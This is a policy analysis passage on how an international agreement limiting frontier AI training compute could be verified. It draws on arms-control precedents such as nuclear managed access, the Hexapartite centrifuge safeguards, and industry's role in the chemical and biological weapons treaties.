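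Having few sites helps inspectors, because a team that returns to the same 20 sites learns what their normal faults look like and whom to ask about them. But an operator who sees the same inspectors every month also learns which faults they accept without investigating.

### What the published designs expect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three use equipment (security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). States could set up the human layers with relatively little preparation, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. States could probably evade the equipment until research advances.

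Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have examined and trust. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the short term, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) later proposed an agreement to restrict the size of training runs, which would require more of states than giving notice.

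| Design | Available now | Still to develop | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Secure chips, network taps, sensors | Depends on research progress |
| Harack and colleagues | Satellites and intelligence, for a broad picture | Monitoring hardware, a jointly trusted data centre | Up to five years of serious effort |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, chip counts, cameras | Secure chips, or a monitoring device added to existing ones | At least two years for chips; under two to design and test the device |
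| Shih and colleagues | Varies by method | Further research and testing | Varies by method |

The estimates differ mainly because the groups make different assumptions about what states will permit. Harack and colleagues assume that military and intelligence agencies use the same computers, so their checks must work without exposing state secrets. Scher and Thiergart assume unusually strong political will. Two years after their report of November 2024, the pilots cover 16 chips and a single rack, so the shorter timetable looks optimistic unless governments pay for much more work. A lack of money for prototypes may not be the obstacle, because *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a small team could build a demonstration version of one monitoring device in a few months.

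The newest design is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who are based in China and the West. They distinguish methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treat them as complementary. They want both countries to be able to trust the work on the tools themselves, and expect practical arrangements to need more testing and talks with public authorities and industry. The testing and talks could take longer than building the devices, since each state would have to approve equipment that its rival also trusts.

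### One building, many customers

Most of these designs are simplest to use in a building where one company does one thing. In a cloud company's building, hundreds of customers may train small models, serve chatbots, rank advertisements or simulate the weather, and the customers may change from week to week. The owner knows who rented which servers, but to repeat a job, inspectors need the model's weights and software, and the customer may have the only copies. A customer who has since left may have deleted both before inspectors choose which job to repeat.

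The five hyperscalers could deal with part of this through their standard contracts, by requiring customers to keep records and accept checks. That would bring thousands of companies under the agreement without separate negotiations, which is an advantage of having so few owners. Some customers would object, and a bank or hospital might move its work to a provider outside the agreement.

Cankaya's taps would copy every tenant's traffic in a single stream, though only hashes would leave the building. The operator would supply a list matching the hashes to jobs, and the machines in the sealed room would check the list. Chips often process several users' requests together, which affects how the results are rounded, but a record of how many requests were processed together is enough to repeat one of them, so inspectors would not need the other users' requests.

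An owner could also divide a data centre into restricted and unrestricted areas. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside. Customers who only use finished models could be placed in these groups, where inspectors would check the limit on the outside connection but not the work itself. Customers who train models or run large simulations would need the unrestricted areas and face more intrusive checks. A bank that only runs a chatbot would therefore have to show inspectors much less than a developer training its next model.

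## Keeping secrets safe during inspection

Any check inside a data centre gives inspectors some information unrelated to compliance. They may learn how often the chips fail, which agencies use the building or how a developer organises its training. A government that is keeping the agreement could refuse a visit for this reason alone. Having few developers may strengthen its case for refusing, because each site holds more of what the country wants to keep secret.

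### How much a state can afford to show

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, although arms races cost both sides a great deal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating may also help an enemy attack or out-arm the inspected state. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

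Their model has two states, a monitor and a host. In each round the monitor either starts a costly conflict, such as a war or an arms race, or offers the host a settlement of their disputes. The host decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to arm in secret. Arming costs money and may fail. The monitor may detect a failed attempt, especially if the host has admitted inspectors. But what the inspectors learn can improve the monitor's chances in a later conflict and worsen the host's.

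Under a deal, the host gets a better settlement in return for not arming. It will keep the deal only if secret arming is a bad bet. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later rounds, the condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has failed so far. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, which is also the largest reward the host can lose by cheating. G is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than if the monitor caught and punished it, and k is the cost of trying to arm.

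Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 20. Cheating then has an expected profit of 8, so the host must face at least a 40% chance of losing its reward of 20. One attempt in ten succeeds and becomes known because it succeeds, so the monitor has to detect at least a third of the others.

Monitoring therefore never has to be perfect. If inspections did the host no military harm, the two states could always find a level of inspection that supported a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The harm sets an upper limit on inspection, because a monitor that learns enough would rather attack or race than keep the deal. If that happens when inspections detect half of all attempts to cheat, any level between a third and a half will work. If it happens at a fifth, no level works and the states make no deal.

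The reference case probably needs less inspection than a ban would. Large training runs stay legal, so a developer that hides one gains only surprise, which makes G smaller. An agreement to give notice saves the two states less than a ban would, so S is smaller too. If both numbers in the example halve, the monitor has to detect about 22% of failed attempts instead of 33%.

### Palaces, battleships and a missile factory

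According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off made Iraq behave as if it had banned weapons when it did not. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that guarded him, which was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

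Between the world wars, Britain had a different kind of secret to hide, its military weakness. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in open yards and spies could count the hulls. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had run down, and a minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had exposed the shortage, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. A government would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out if its AI chips broke down more often, or its developers were further behind, than its rivals believed.

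The third example is a success. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories and decided they could not accept their own proposal. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor to show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

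The Soviet government had also come to see inspections as less dangerous. Its political leaders concluded that the military opposed them more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. A government's estimate of the harm inspections would do can therefore fall without any new technology.

Coe and Vaynman's cases cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They show that the trade-off has blocked agreements in very different circumstances, but three selected settings cannot show how often it was the main obstacle. Much of the evidence is also about what officials feared, and officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons can claim to fear spying.

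### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later argued that two properties make the trade-off worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, judging by what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely, and if integration is also high, they will see more unrelated secrets.

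Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapon technologies as high or low on each property. Some scores changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
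| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States reached some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. The only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. |

Space technology moved from the best group to the worst. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell what the Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s armed forces and many businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers signed an agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons at the time failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it did not belong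 there.

Nuclear plants show that low distinguishability, or difficulty telling civilian from military use, can be manageable. The same equipment can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. Governments let them in partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's military and industry, so a visitor learns little there about its tanks or aircraft.

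The pattern supports the theory, though the best group contains only two cases and each score is a judgement that another researcher might make differently. Relations between the states also varied a good deal between cases.

### Where frontier compute falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the worst group. They argue that the signs of military use will lie deep in the software, while the technology spreads through both armies and economies. The reference case covers only the compute for large training runs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, analyses an agreement of the same kind and places frontier compute between missile silos and biotechnology. A big cluster of chips is a visible industrial site that needs a lot of power and cooling, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once.

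Inspectors can identify a frontier AI data centre more easily than they can tell what its chips are doing. A satellite can pick out a large site, but even a person walking between the racks cannot see whether the chips are training a model or answering customers, or whether a model is for military use. Converting a site from civilian to military work may take no longer than loading a different program. The reference case avoids part of this difficulty because it covers every run above the threshold, whoever ordered it, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is military. They do have to tell a large training run from other heavy computing, and the workload checks that might do so are still at the pilot stage.

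Data centers are highly integrated, since one cloud building may serve hundreds of unrelated customers. But developers can partly control this. A developer could reserve one campus for training and keep military and cloud customers elsewhere, which would make that campus less integrated and more like a nuclear plant. The developer would lose money, though, whenever the chips sat idle between training runs.

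For technologies in the worst group, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that agreements limit how states use the technology rather than whether they possess it. A rule on releasing models would follow that advice, since everyone can see a public release. But the other state could respond only after the release.

### What one visit would reveal

According to Daley, a monitor checking that a training run was below a threshold could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

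A single dishonest inspector or hidden recorder could do more damage in a concentrated industry, because each visit is more likely to reach a site with valuable secrets. Suppose that developers use their best training methods at 20 sites. If those are the only sites in the country, every visit puts the methods at risk. If the country has 1,000 sites, five random visits have only about a 10% chance of reaching any of the 20. With fewer sites, inspectors can make fewer visits and still see the same share of them, but some secrets need to leak only once.

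Having few developers also makes it harder to keep a company anonymous. Suppose the inspectorate reports only that one run above the threshold is under way. A rival would learn little from this if the country had 50 developers capable of such a run, but if it had five, the rival could probably work out whose run it was from public information about hiring, power use and recent releases.

On the other hand, a government can afford much better protection for each site if there are only a few. If it cost $50 million to fit out one data centre with screened routes, a sealed room for the checks and specially made instruments, 20 sites would cost $1 billion and 1,000 would cost $50 billion. The missile treaty's sensor was practical partly because negotiators had narrowed the problem to one factory. Coe and Vaynman also expect large, scarce facilities to need less intrusive inspection. They contrast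 the few large plants that make nuclear material with turning that material into a weapon, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases.

A government might prefer to keep its military data centres out of the agreement. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar arrangement in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think such a deal can still work, because wider access might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. An AI agreement has less room for exceptions, because a single exempt data centre with 8,000 H100s could complete a run at the threshold in a year.

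### Managed access

Nuclear inspectors already have a procedure, called managed access, for visiting places that contain secrets. Inspections take place under agreed limits that let the host shield information unrelated to compliance. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how this works under the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider rights of access. The agency can ask to see any place on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice. The host may restrict what inspectors see, but must declare the restrictions and the reasons for them in advance. The restrictions must not prevent inspectors from establishing that there is no undeclared activity. If the host hides too much, the agency can take the matter to its governing board, and inspectors usually return once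 the two sides have clarified the limits.

The inspecting agency also has a duty to take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets, which the UK Government (2024) restated in its protocol with the agency.

At a data centre, the host could cover screens and customers' labels, then escort inspectors to the racks they had chosen. This would work well for counting chips, because a visitor cannot see a model's weights or training code by looking at a rack. The cables and cooling equipment might still reveal something about how the developer trains its models. Managed access is less help with a workload check, because inspectors need to test data from the computing job itself, and the host can't hide that data without preventing the test.

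### Inspectors and instruments that reveal less

States can reduce the risk by sending a third party that tells the rival state only whether the host is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that in principle this removes the trade-off completely. In practice, both states must believe that the third party would report a violation and that no intelligence service has infiltrated it. Iraq's experience with United Nations inspectors gives them reason to doubt this. American and Soviet inspection teams during the Cold War also routinely included intelligence staff, as Vaynman (2021) notes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, and each side quietly accepted this.

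Instruments can protect secrets better than human inspectors can. Vaynman describes research on nuclear warhead sensors fitted with an information barrier, which removes details of the weapon's design and passes on only what inspectors need. Other researchers use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that two objects are the same without revealing what either is like. The host also needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, or proof that the instrument collects only what the two sides agreed. To provide this proof, the monitoring side may have to explain how its own technology works, which it might prefer to keep secret.

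The monitor and the host have reason to build instruments jointly, because the host will suspect a hidden transmitter in any device the monitor supplies, and the monitor will suspect false readings from any device the host supplies. They could agree on a design and make several identical copies. The monitor would choose one at random to install, and each side would take another apart to look for changes. A small group of engineers could do this for 20 sites, but 1,000 sites would need a factory that both sides trusted.

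Some secrets cannot be filtered out because inspectors need them. Vaynman gives the example of an agreement that requires states to reveal where their military bases are, which also gives an enemy a list of targets. A rival would likewise learn from a declaration of data centres where a country's compute is and how much it has, and no instrument can verify those facts while hiding them. The loss is smaller for the largest campuses, since satellites have already found many of them. But a rival would still learn a good deal from an exact chip count, because outside estimates for a single site can vary by a factor of four.

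### Daley's test for a monitoring system

Daley makes demonstrable control a requirement for the whole agreement and calls this requirement filterability. Evidence of compliance must be separable from the secrets around it, both technically and in how the inspectorate works. The inspected state must also be able to check what the inspectorate collected, kept and passed on, so a promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need would not be enough.

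His main worry is that attempts to solve one problem make another worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides. The other state is then less sure of compliance, and opponents of the agreement there use the doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI may speed up this cycle, because a system that can find an undeclared run in the data can also find other things in it. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival with better tools could extract from the same data years later.

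Answers that reveal almost nothing individually can expose secrets when combined. If a monitor reports once a day whether a declared run is in progress, three months of reports would show every interruption and how long the developer took to recover. Combined with satellite images and purchasing records, the reports could help a rival judge how reliable the country's chips are. Daley therefore wants tests of how much someone could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other sources, as well as limits on how long the inspectorate keeps data.

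Even with good tests, the two governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Negotiators of an AI agreement could argue for just as long about whether inspectors must have a 90% or a 99% chance of detecting an undeclared run.

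Daley suggests that companies and scientists from both countries start testing possible systems before their governments commit to a position. He cites the precedent of an international group of experts that spent two decades working on ways to detect nuclear tests, and a later treaty adopted many of their methods. AI would need much shorter cycles.

Daley doesn't claim that anyone has met his requirement. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says that whether frontier compute monitoring can meet the requirement against a hostile state "remains conjecture". For now, filterability is a good way to reject bad designs, but it doesn't show that an acceptable design exists.

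### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

A small group of countries once solved a problem of this kind. A gas centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in fast cylinders, which are connected by pipes into groups called cascades. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can make material for bombs if the operator rearranges the pipes, so inspectors wanted to enter the cascade halls. The operators wanted to keep them out because the centrifuge design was valuable to competitors and to any government seeking a bomb.

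Inspectors who arrived at the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands were told they could not enter, according to a former International Atomic Energy Agency negotiator interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* by PNNL, an American government laboratory. They could check material outside the halls, but that could not show whether the plant was enriching uranium beyond the declared level. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) found that such disagreements had delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

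In November 1980 the six holders of centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began a joint study with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that they concluded the best solution was "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, they reached this conclusion on 4 February 1983 and wanted the same rules to apply to every holder.

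Durst and colleagues describe how the visits worked in 2009. Inspectors came 4 to 14 times a year and usually asked to enter within two hours. They looked for rearranged pipes, measured the enrichment of the gas through the pipe walls and wiped surfaces to collect traces of uranium. To spot changes, they compared the hall with reference photographs, which were kept at the plant in a container sealed by both the agency and the national authorities. Inspectors did not need to see the rotors or bearings inside the centrifuges. Cameras were generally not allowed in the halls, and some countries did not admit inspectors at night or at weekends.

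All six governments committed themselves to the arrangement for existing and future plants, including the United States and Britain, which as nuclear-weapon states had no general duty to accept inspections. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012) still lists it among the standard inspections almost 30 years later. Urenco, the company behind the Almelo plant, is now developing a centre in England where inspectors can test new equipment (Urenco, 2024). The project did not deal with secret plants. Its members agreed on what inspectors would do in the halls, but they never settled their disagreement over whether inspectors should be looking for undeclared activity at all.

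### Why the centrifuge holders could agree

Having only six members probably helped, since their governments could write one set of rules for all their plants. But they were also allies or close partners, and Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium together through Urenco. Each member already had centrifuges, so it had less to learn from another's plant than an outsider would. They all wanted to keep the technology from spreading, and none was inspecting another to find out whether that country was about to gain a military lead.

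Even these partners, who were in the same business, found it difficult. Walker's documents show that by late 1981 the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would make their own deal over Almelo. The United States and China should expect a much longer negotiation, because each would be opening its most valuable sites to the country it most wants to stay ahead of.

The layout of a centrifuge plant also made agreement easier, because inspectors could examine the evidence in the pipes without seeing the secret inside the casings. A data centre offers a similar separation for counting chips, but not for checking what they compute.

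Short-notice inspections also work better for centrifuges than for computing jobs. An operator can stop a computing job in minutes, but would struggle to restore a rearranged cascade and remove every trace of uranium within two hours. Even with 14 visits a year at random times, inspectors would have only about a 70% chance of arriving during a 30-day training run. With four visits, the chance would be about 30%.

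## Winning industry's cooperation: chemical and biological weapons

The governments in the Hexapartite project worked closely with the few companies whose centrifuge plants inspectors wanted to enter. Chemical weapons were a harder problem, because their ingredients also go into pesticides, medicines and plastics, and thousands of private companies make or use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, still opened ordinary chemical plants to international inspectors. An attempt to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001. The American chemical industry had supported inspections for chemical weapons, while the drug industry resisted most of those proposed for biological weapons. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of why companies cooperate and how much their cooperation matters.

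### How chemical companies joined the negotiations

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas in the First World War and later lobbied successfully against US ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, traces the industry's later support for arms control to the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could ruin their reputation.

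In 1978 the American delegation to the chemical weapons talks invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise it. The association's members, 180 companies by the early 1990s, owned more than 90% of the country's chemical production capacity. The association began supporting a ban the same year. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales, and they wanted to help write the rules rather than leave them to diplomats. They also expected that opposing a ban would make them look terrible. Executives from ten large companies later met US officials regularly to discuss unresolved points.

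Other countries' industries joined in 1989, at a conference in Canberra where diplomats met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe promised to work with governments towards a global ban. Industry representatives then met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) calls these meetings highly useful.

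In June 1991 the associations proposed that inspectors also make random visits to any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The draft treaty concentrated on plants making listed dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Random inspections would spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. The US government liked the proposal at first but then worried that it would expose sensitive military sites. Negotiators accepted a narrower version.

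Governments also held national trial inspections, rehearsing the treaty's procedures at sites in their own countries. Greco describes these as a way to prepare states for the treaty and to find improvements to the draft. Will Carpenter of the chemical company Monsanto represented American industry in the trials and the negotiations. He said companies had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty would need.

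### Protecting trade secrets

The companies worried mainly about industrial espionage, because inspection teams would be multinational and might include people from countries with competing firms. The negotiators responded with managed access, which is also used at nuclear sites. A company may cover equipment or lock up documents, but the host state must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. The treaty also limits the length of routine visits, and an annex forbids inspectors to reveal information unrelated to a violation.

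The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might increase the risk of espionage only marginally, since competitors had many other ways to steal secrets. Experience has supported this so far. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2008 paper by the International Council of Chemical Associations, reported no major problems with inspectors' handling of confidential information. The council's members represented about 80% of world chemical production and had good reason to complain about leaks, though they could not have reported thefts they hadn't noticed.

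### The fight over ratification

Industry's support mattered most in the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. In September 1996, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recommended approving the Chemical Weapons Convention, subject to 7 conditions and 11 declarations (*Senate Executive Report 104-33*), although its chairman, Jesse Helms, was a leading opponent. The Clinton administration postponed the vote that month after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, considers the chemical industry's strong endorsement crucial to that result.

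The companies stood to gain commercially from ratification, as DuPont had from the ozone treaty. The chemical weapons treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and after three years it bans trade in some of them. If the United States had stayed out, American exporters would have lost customers to competitors in member states.

Despite their support, the US government was slow to comply with the treaty and restricted inspections. According to Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law that put the treaty into effect at home, and included exemptions that weakened it. One lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and another bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. By mid-1999 the United States had still not declared its industrial sites, and Italy, China, France and Germany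 were among the countries threatening to halt inspections on their own territory until it did. Early inspections of American military sites also went badly. On one visit the inspectors had brought the wrong plug adapter, and their hosts would neither lend them one nor let them buy one.

### Four tiers of industrial sites

The treaty sorts industrial sites by how easily someone could turn their chemicals into weapons. The most dangerous chemicals are in Schedule 1, and the other tiers cover chemicals with progressively more ordinary uses.

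| Tier | Examples | Yearly output that allows routine inspection | Notice | Limit on visits to a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin and other agents with little or no commercial use | 10 kilograms | 24 hours | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in pen ink but one step from mustard gas | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | Two a year |
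| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | Two a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | Two a year |

Companies generally have to report production at lower levels than these, starting at 100 grams for Schedule 1. The two lowest tiers also share a limit on the number of inspections in each country. Under these thresholds, a small laboratory making a nerve agent for research can face stricter checks than a huge plastics factory.

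The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Of the treaty's 193 members, 88 declared relevant sites or activities for 2023, according to OPCW (2025). Together they declare roughly 5,000 industrial sites, most in the lowest tier. The paperwork is considerable even for a medium-sized country. UK officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

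OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries between 1997 and August 2025. According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, the OPCW met its target of 200 inspections in 2024. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026, and India (2025) has urged it to return to its pre-pandemic level of 241 a year.

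At 210 inspections a year, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 24 years, although they visit sites in the higher tiers more often. If the same inspectors covered only 20 AI campuses, they could visit each one ten times a year. Having few sites would therefore allow much more frequent inspections, but the chemical treaty shows that inspectors can gain access to an industry with many sites.

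The low frequency fits industry's view of routine inspections, which ICCA says companies have always regarded as a way to build confidence, not to detect violations. ICCA wants states to pursue suspected violations through challenge inspections. Any member state can request one at short notice, at any place in another member state, and the host cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it.

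No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria, whose government kept using chemical weapons after joining the treaty and tried to mislead the OPCW about its secret programme. The OPCW used other kinds of investigation there. The chemical industry has therefore cooperated for almost 30 years with a system whose main tool for catching violators has never been used.

### The biological weapons protocol

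The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In January 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would create an inspection system. Under the draft's main provisions, states would declare laboratories and factories that could make biological weapons, and inspectors would investigate suspected violations and also make visits without any suspicion.

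Biological production is harder to judge than chemical production. Making a useful stock of mustard gas or sarin means producing many tonnes of it in a large plant. But Tucker estimates that a 50-litre fermentor, a tank for growing microbes, could produce a deadly arsenal of anthrax within weeks. Legitimate work can also look like weapons work until a late stage. To make a vaccine against botulinum toxin, a company first produces a large quantity of the toxin and then inactivates it with formaldehyde. An inspector who arrived before the inactivation step would have to judge what the company intended to do next.

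The main American drug industry association, PhRMA, supported the protocol's aims but wanted narrow inspections. It set out its conditions in 1996:

- Inspectors should enter a company's site only to investigate an alleged violation.
- Three-quarters of the protocol's governing council should have to approve each investigation.
- The company should have the last word on which information was confidential.
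- The inspected state should be able to reject individual inspectors.

PhRMA's voting rule would have reversed the one for chemical weapons. The OPCW's council has 41 members, and a state needs 31 votes to stop a challenge inspection. On a council of the same size, PhRMA's rule would have required 31 votes to start one, so any 11 members could have blocked it by withholding their support.

PhRMA argued that its members had more to lose than makers of bulk chemicals. Tucker reports an estimate that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. A microbe also copies itself, so a thief would need only a few cells. Companies also feared that an unfounded accusation of making germ weapons could damage their reputations and frighten customers away.

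### The Pfizer visit and the deadlock in Washington

Some of the drug companies' distrust came from an earlier round of visits. In 1992, after years of suspicion about the former Soviet weapons programme, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. In February 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana, on the site of a US Army factory built in the Second World War to make biological weapons. The State Department coordinated the visit poorly, which left the industry more wary of foreign inspectors. Meanwhile, Russia kept American and British visitors out of the most suspicious parts of its own sites, and by 1996 the three countries had abandoned the arrangement. A drug company could reasonably conclude that it had taken a risk and its government had got little in return.

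The US government then spent three years unable to agree on a position for the protocol talks. The departments of defence, energy and commerce wanted less intrusive inspections, partly to protect military research. Staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, wanted stronger ones. PhRMA met these officials in September 1997 and pressed them to settle on a position. In January 1998 the government produced a compromise without consulting PhRMA. It ruled out random visits and required a simple majority to approve an investigation. It also included visits to clear up problems in a declaration. PhRMA objected that hostile states might use these visits to harass companies.

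Tucker contrasts this with the chemical weapons talks, where the government had worked with companies for years. He warned in 1998 that the damaged relationship could prevent the Senate from ratifying a protocol.

Relations did improve. In August 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, set out what members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured strong inspections, could both accept. They agreed on annual declarations, investigations of suspected violations and managed access for every visit. They also agreed that site managers, not government officials, should decide what inspectors saw at private plants. They still disagreed about visits that no accusation had prompted. The scientists considered these visits essential, while the companies thought the risks outweighed the benefit.

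### Who killed the protocol?

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, announced that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. Whitehair and Brugger summarise his reasons in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*: the inspections would have had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at sites with something to hide, and would have put at risk companies' secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons. A government review had found 37 problems with the text. Most countries saw no point in continuing without the United States, and the talks ended the next month.

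Some critics blamed the drug industry. When reporters asked Mahley about this, he said it was "incorrect" to attribute the decision to industry lobbying, according to USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said all the government's agencies had judged whether the protocol would improve security at an acceptable cost. A negotiator would probably deny that lobbyists had decided his government's policy, so his answer proves little by itself.

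Better evidence is that the agencies had research of their own to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment bought on the open market. Officials described both projects as defensive research, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. The agencies therefore had a strong reason to oppose the protocol, whatever drug companies wanted.

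Later scholars have put most of the responsibility on the government but some on the companies, whose demands helped weaken the planned inspections. Officials then rejected the protocol partly because the inspections were weak. But any industry will try to limit regulation, and it was the government's job to decide whether the protocol was worth the burden on business.

The change of president may also have mattered. Colin Powell, President Bush's secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons under Clinton, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. If she was right, industry's objections alone would not have stopped it. But she was defending her own administration's record, and its officials had argued among themselves for years.

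The protocol might have failed even with American support. An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country at the final session that did not support it. But some of the hard-line non-aligned countries were no keener on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*. They may have let the United States take the blame.

### Why the two treaties ended differently

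Two cases are too few to separate all the possible explanations, but they do rule out the simplest one, that an industry cooperates only if it has few companies. The chemical treaty won the industry's support even though it covers far more companies than the handful that train frontier AI models. Negotiators had a small number of organisations to talk to. One association could speak for over 90% of American chemical production, and a few more could speak for much of the rest of the world. An industry with thousands of firms can therefore be easy to negotiate with if it is well organised, although inspectors still have to visit the firms one by one.

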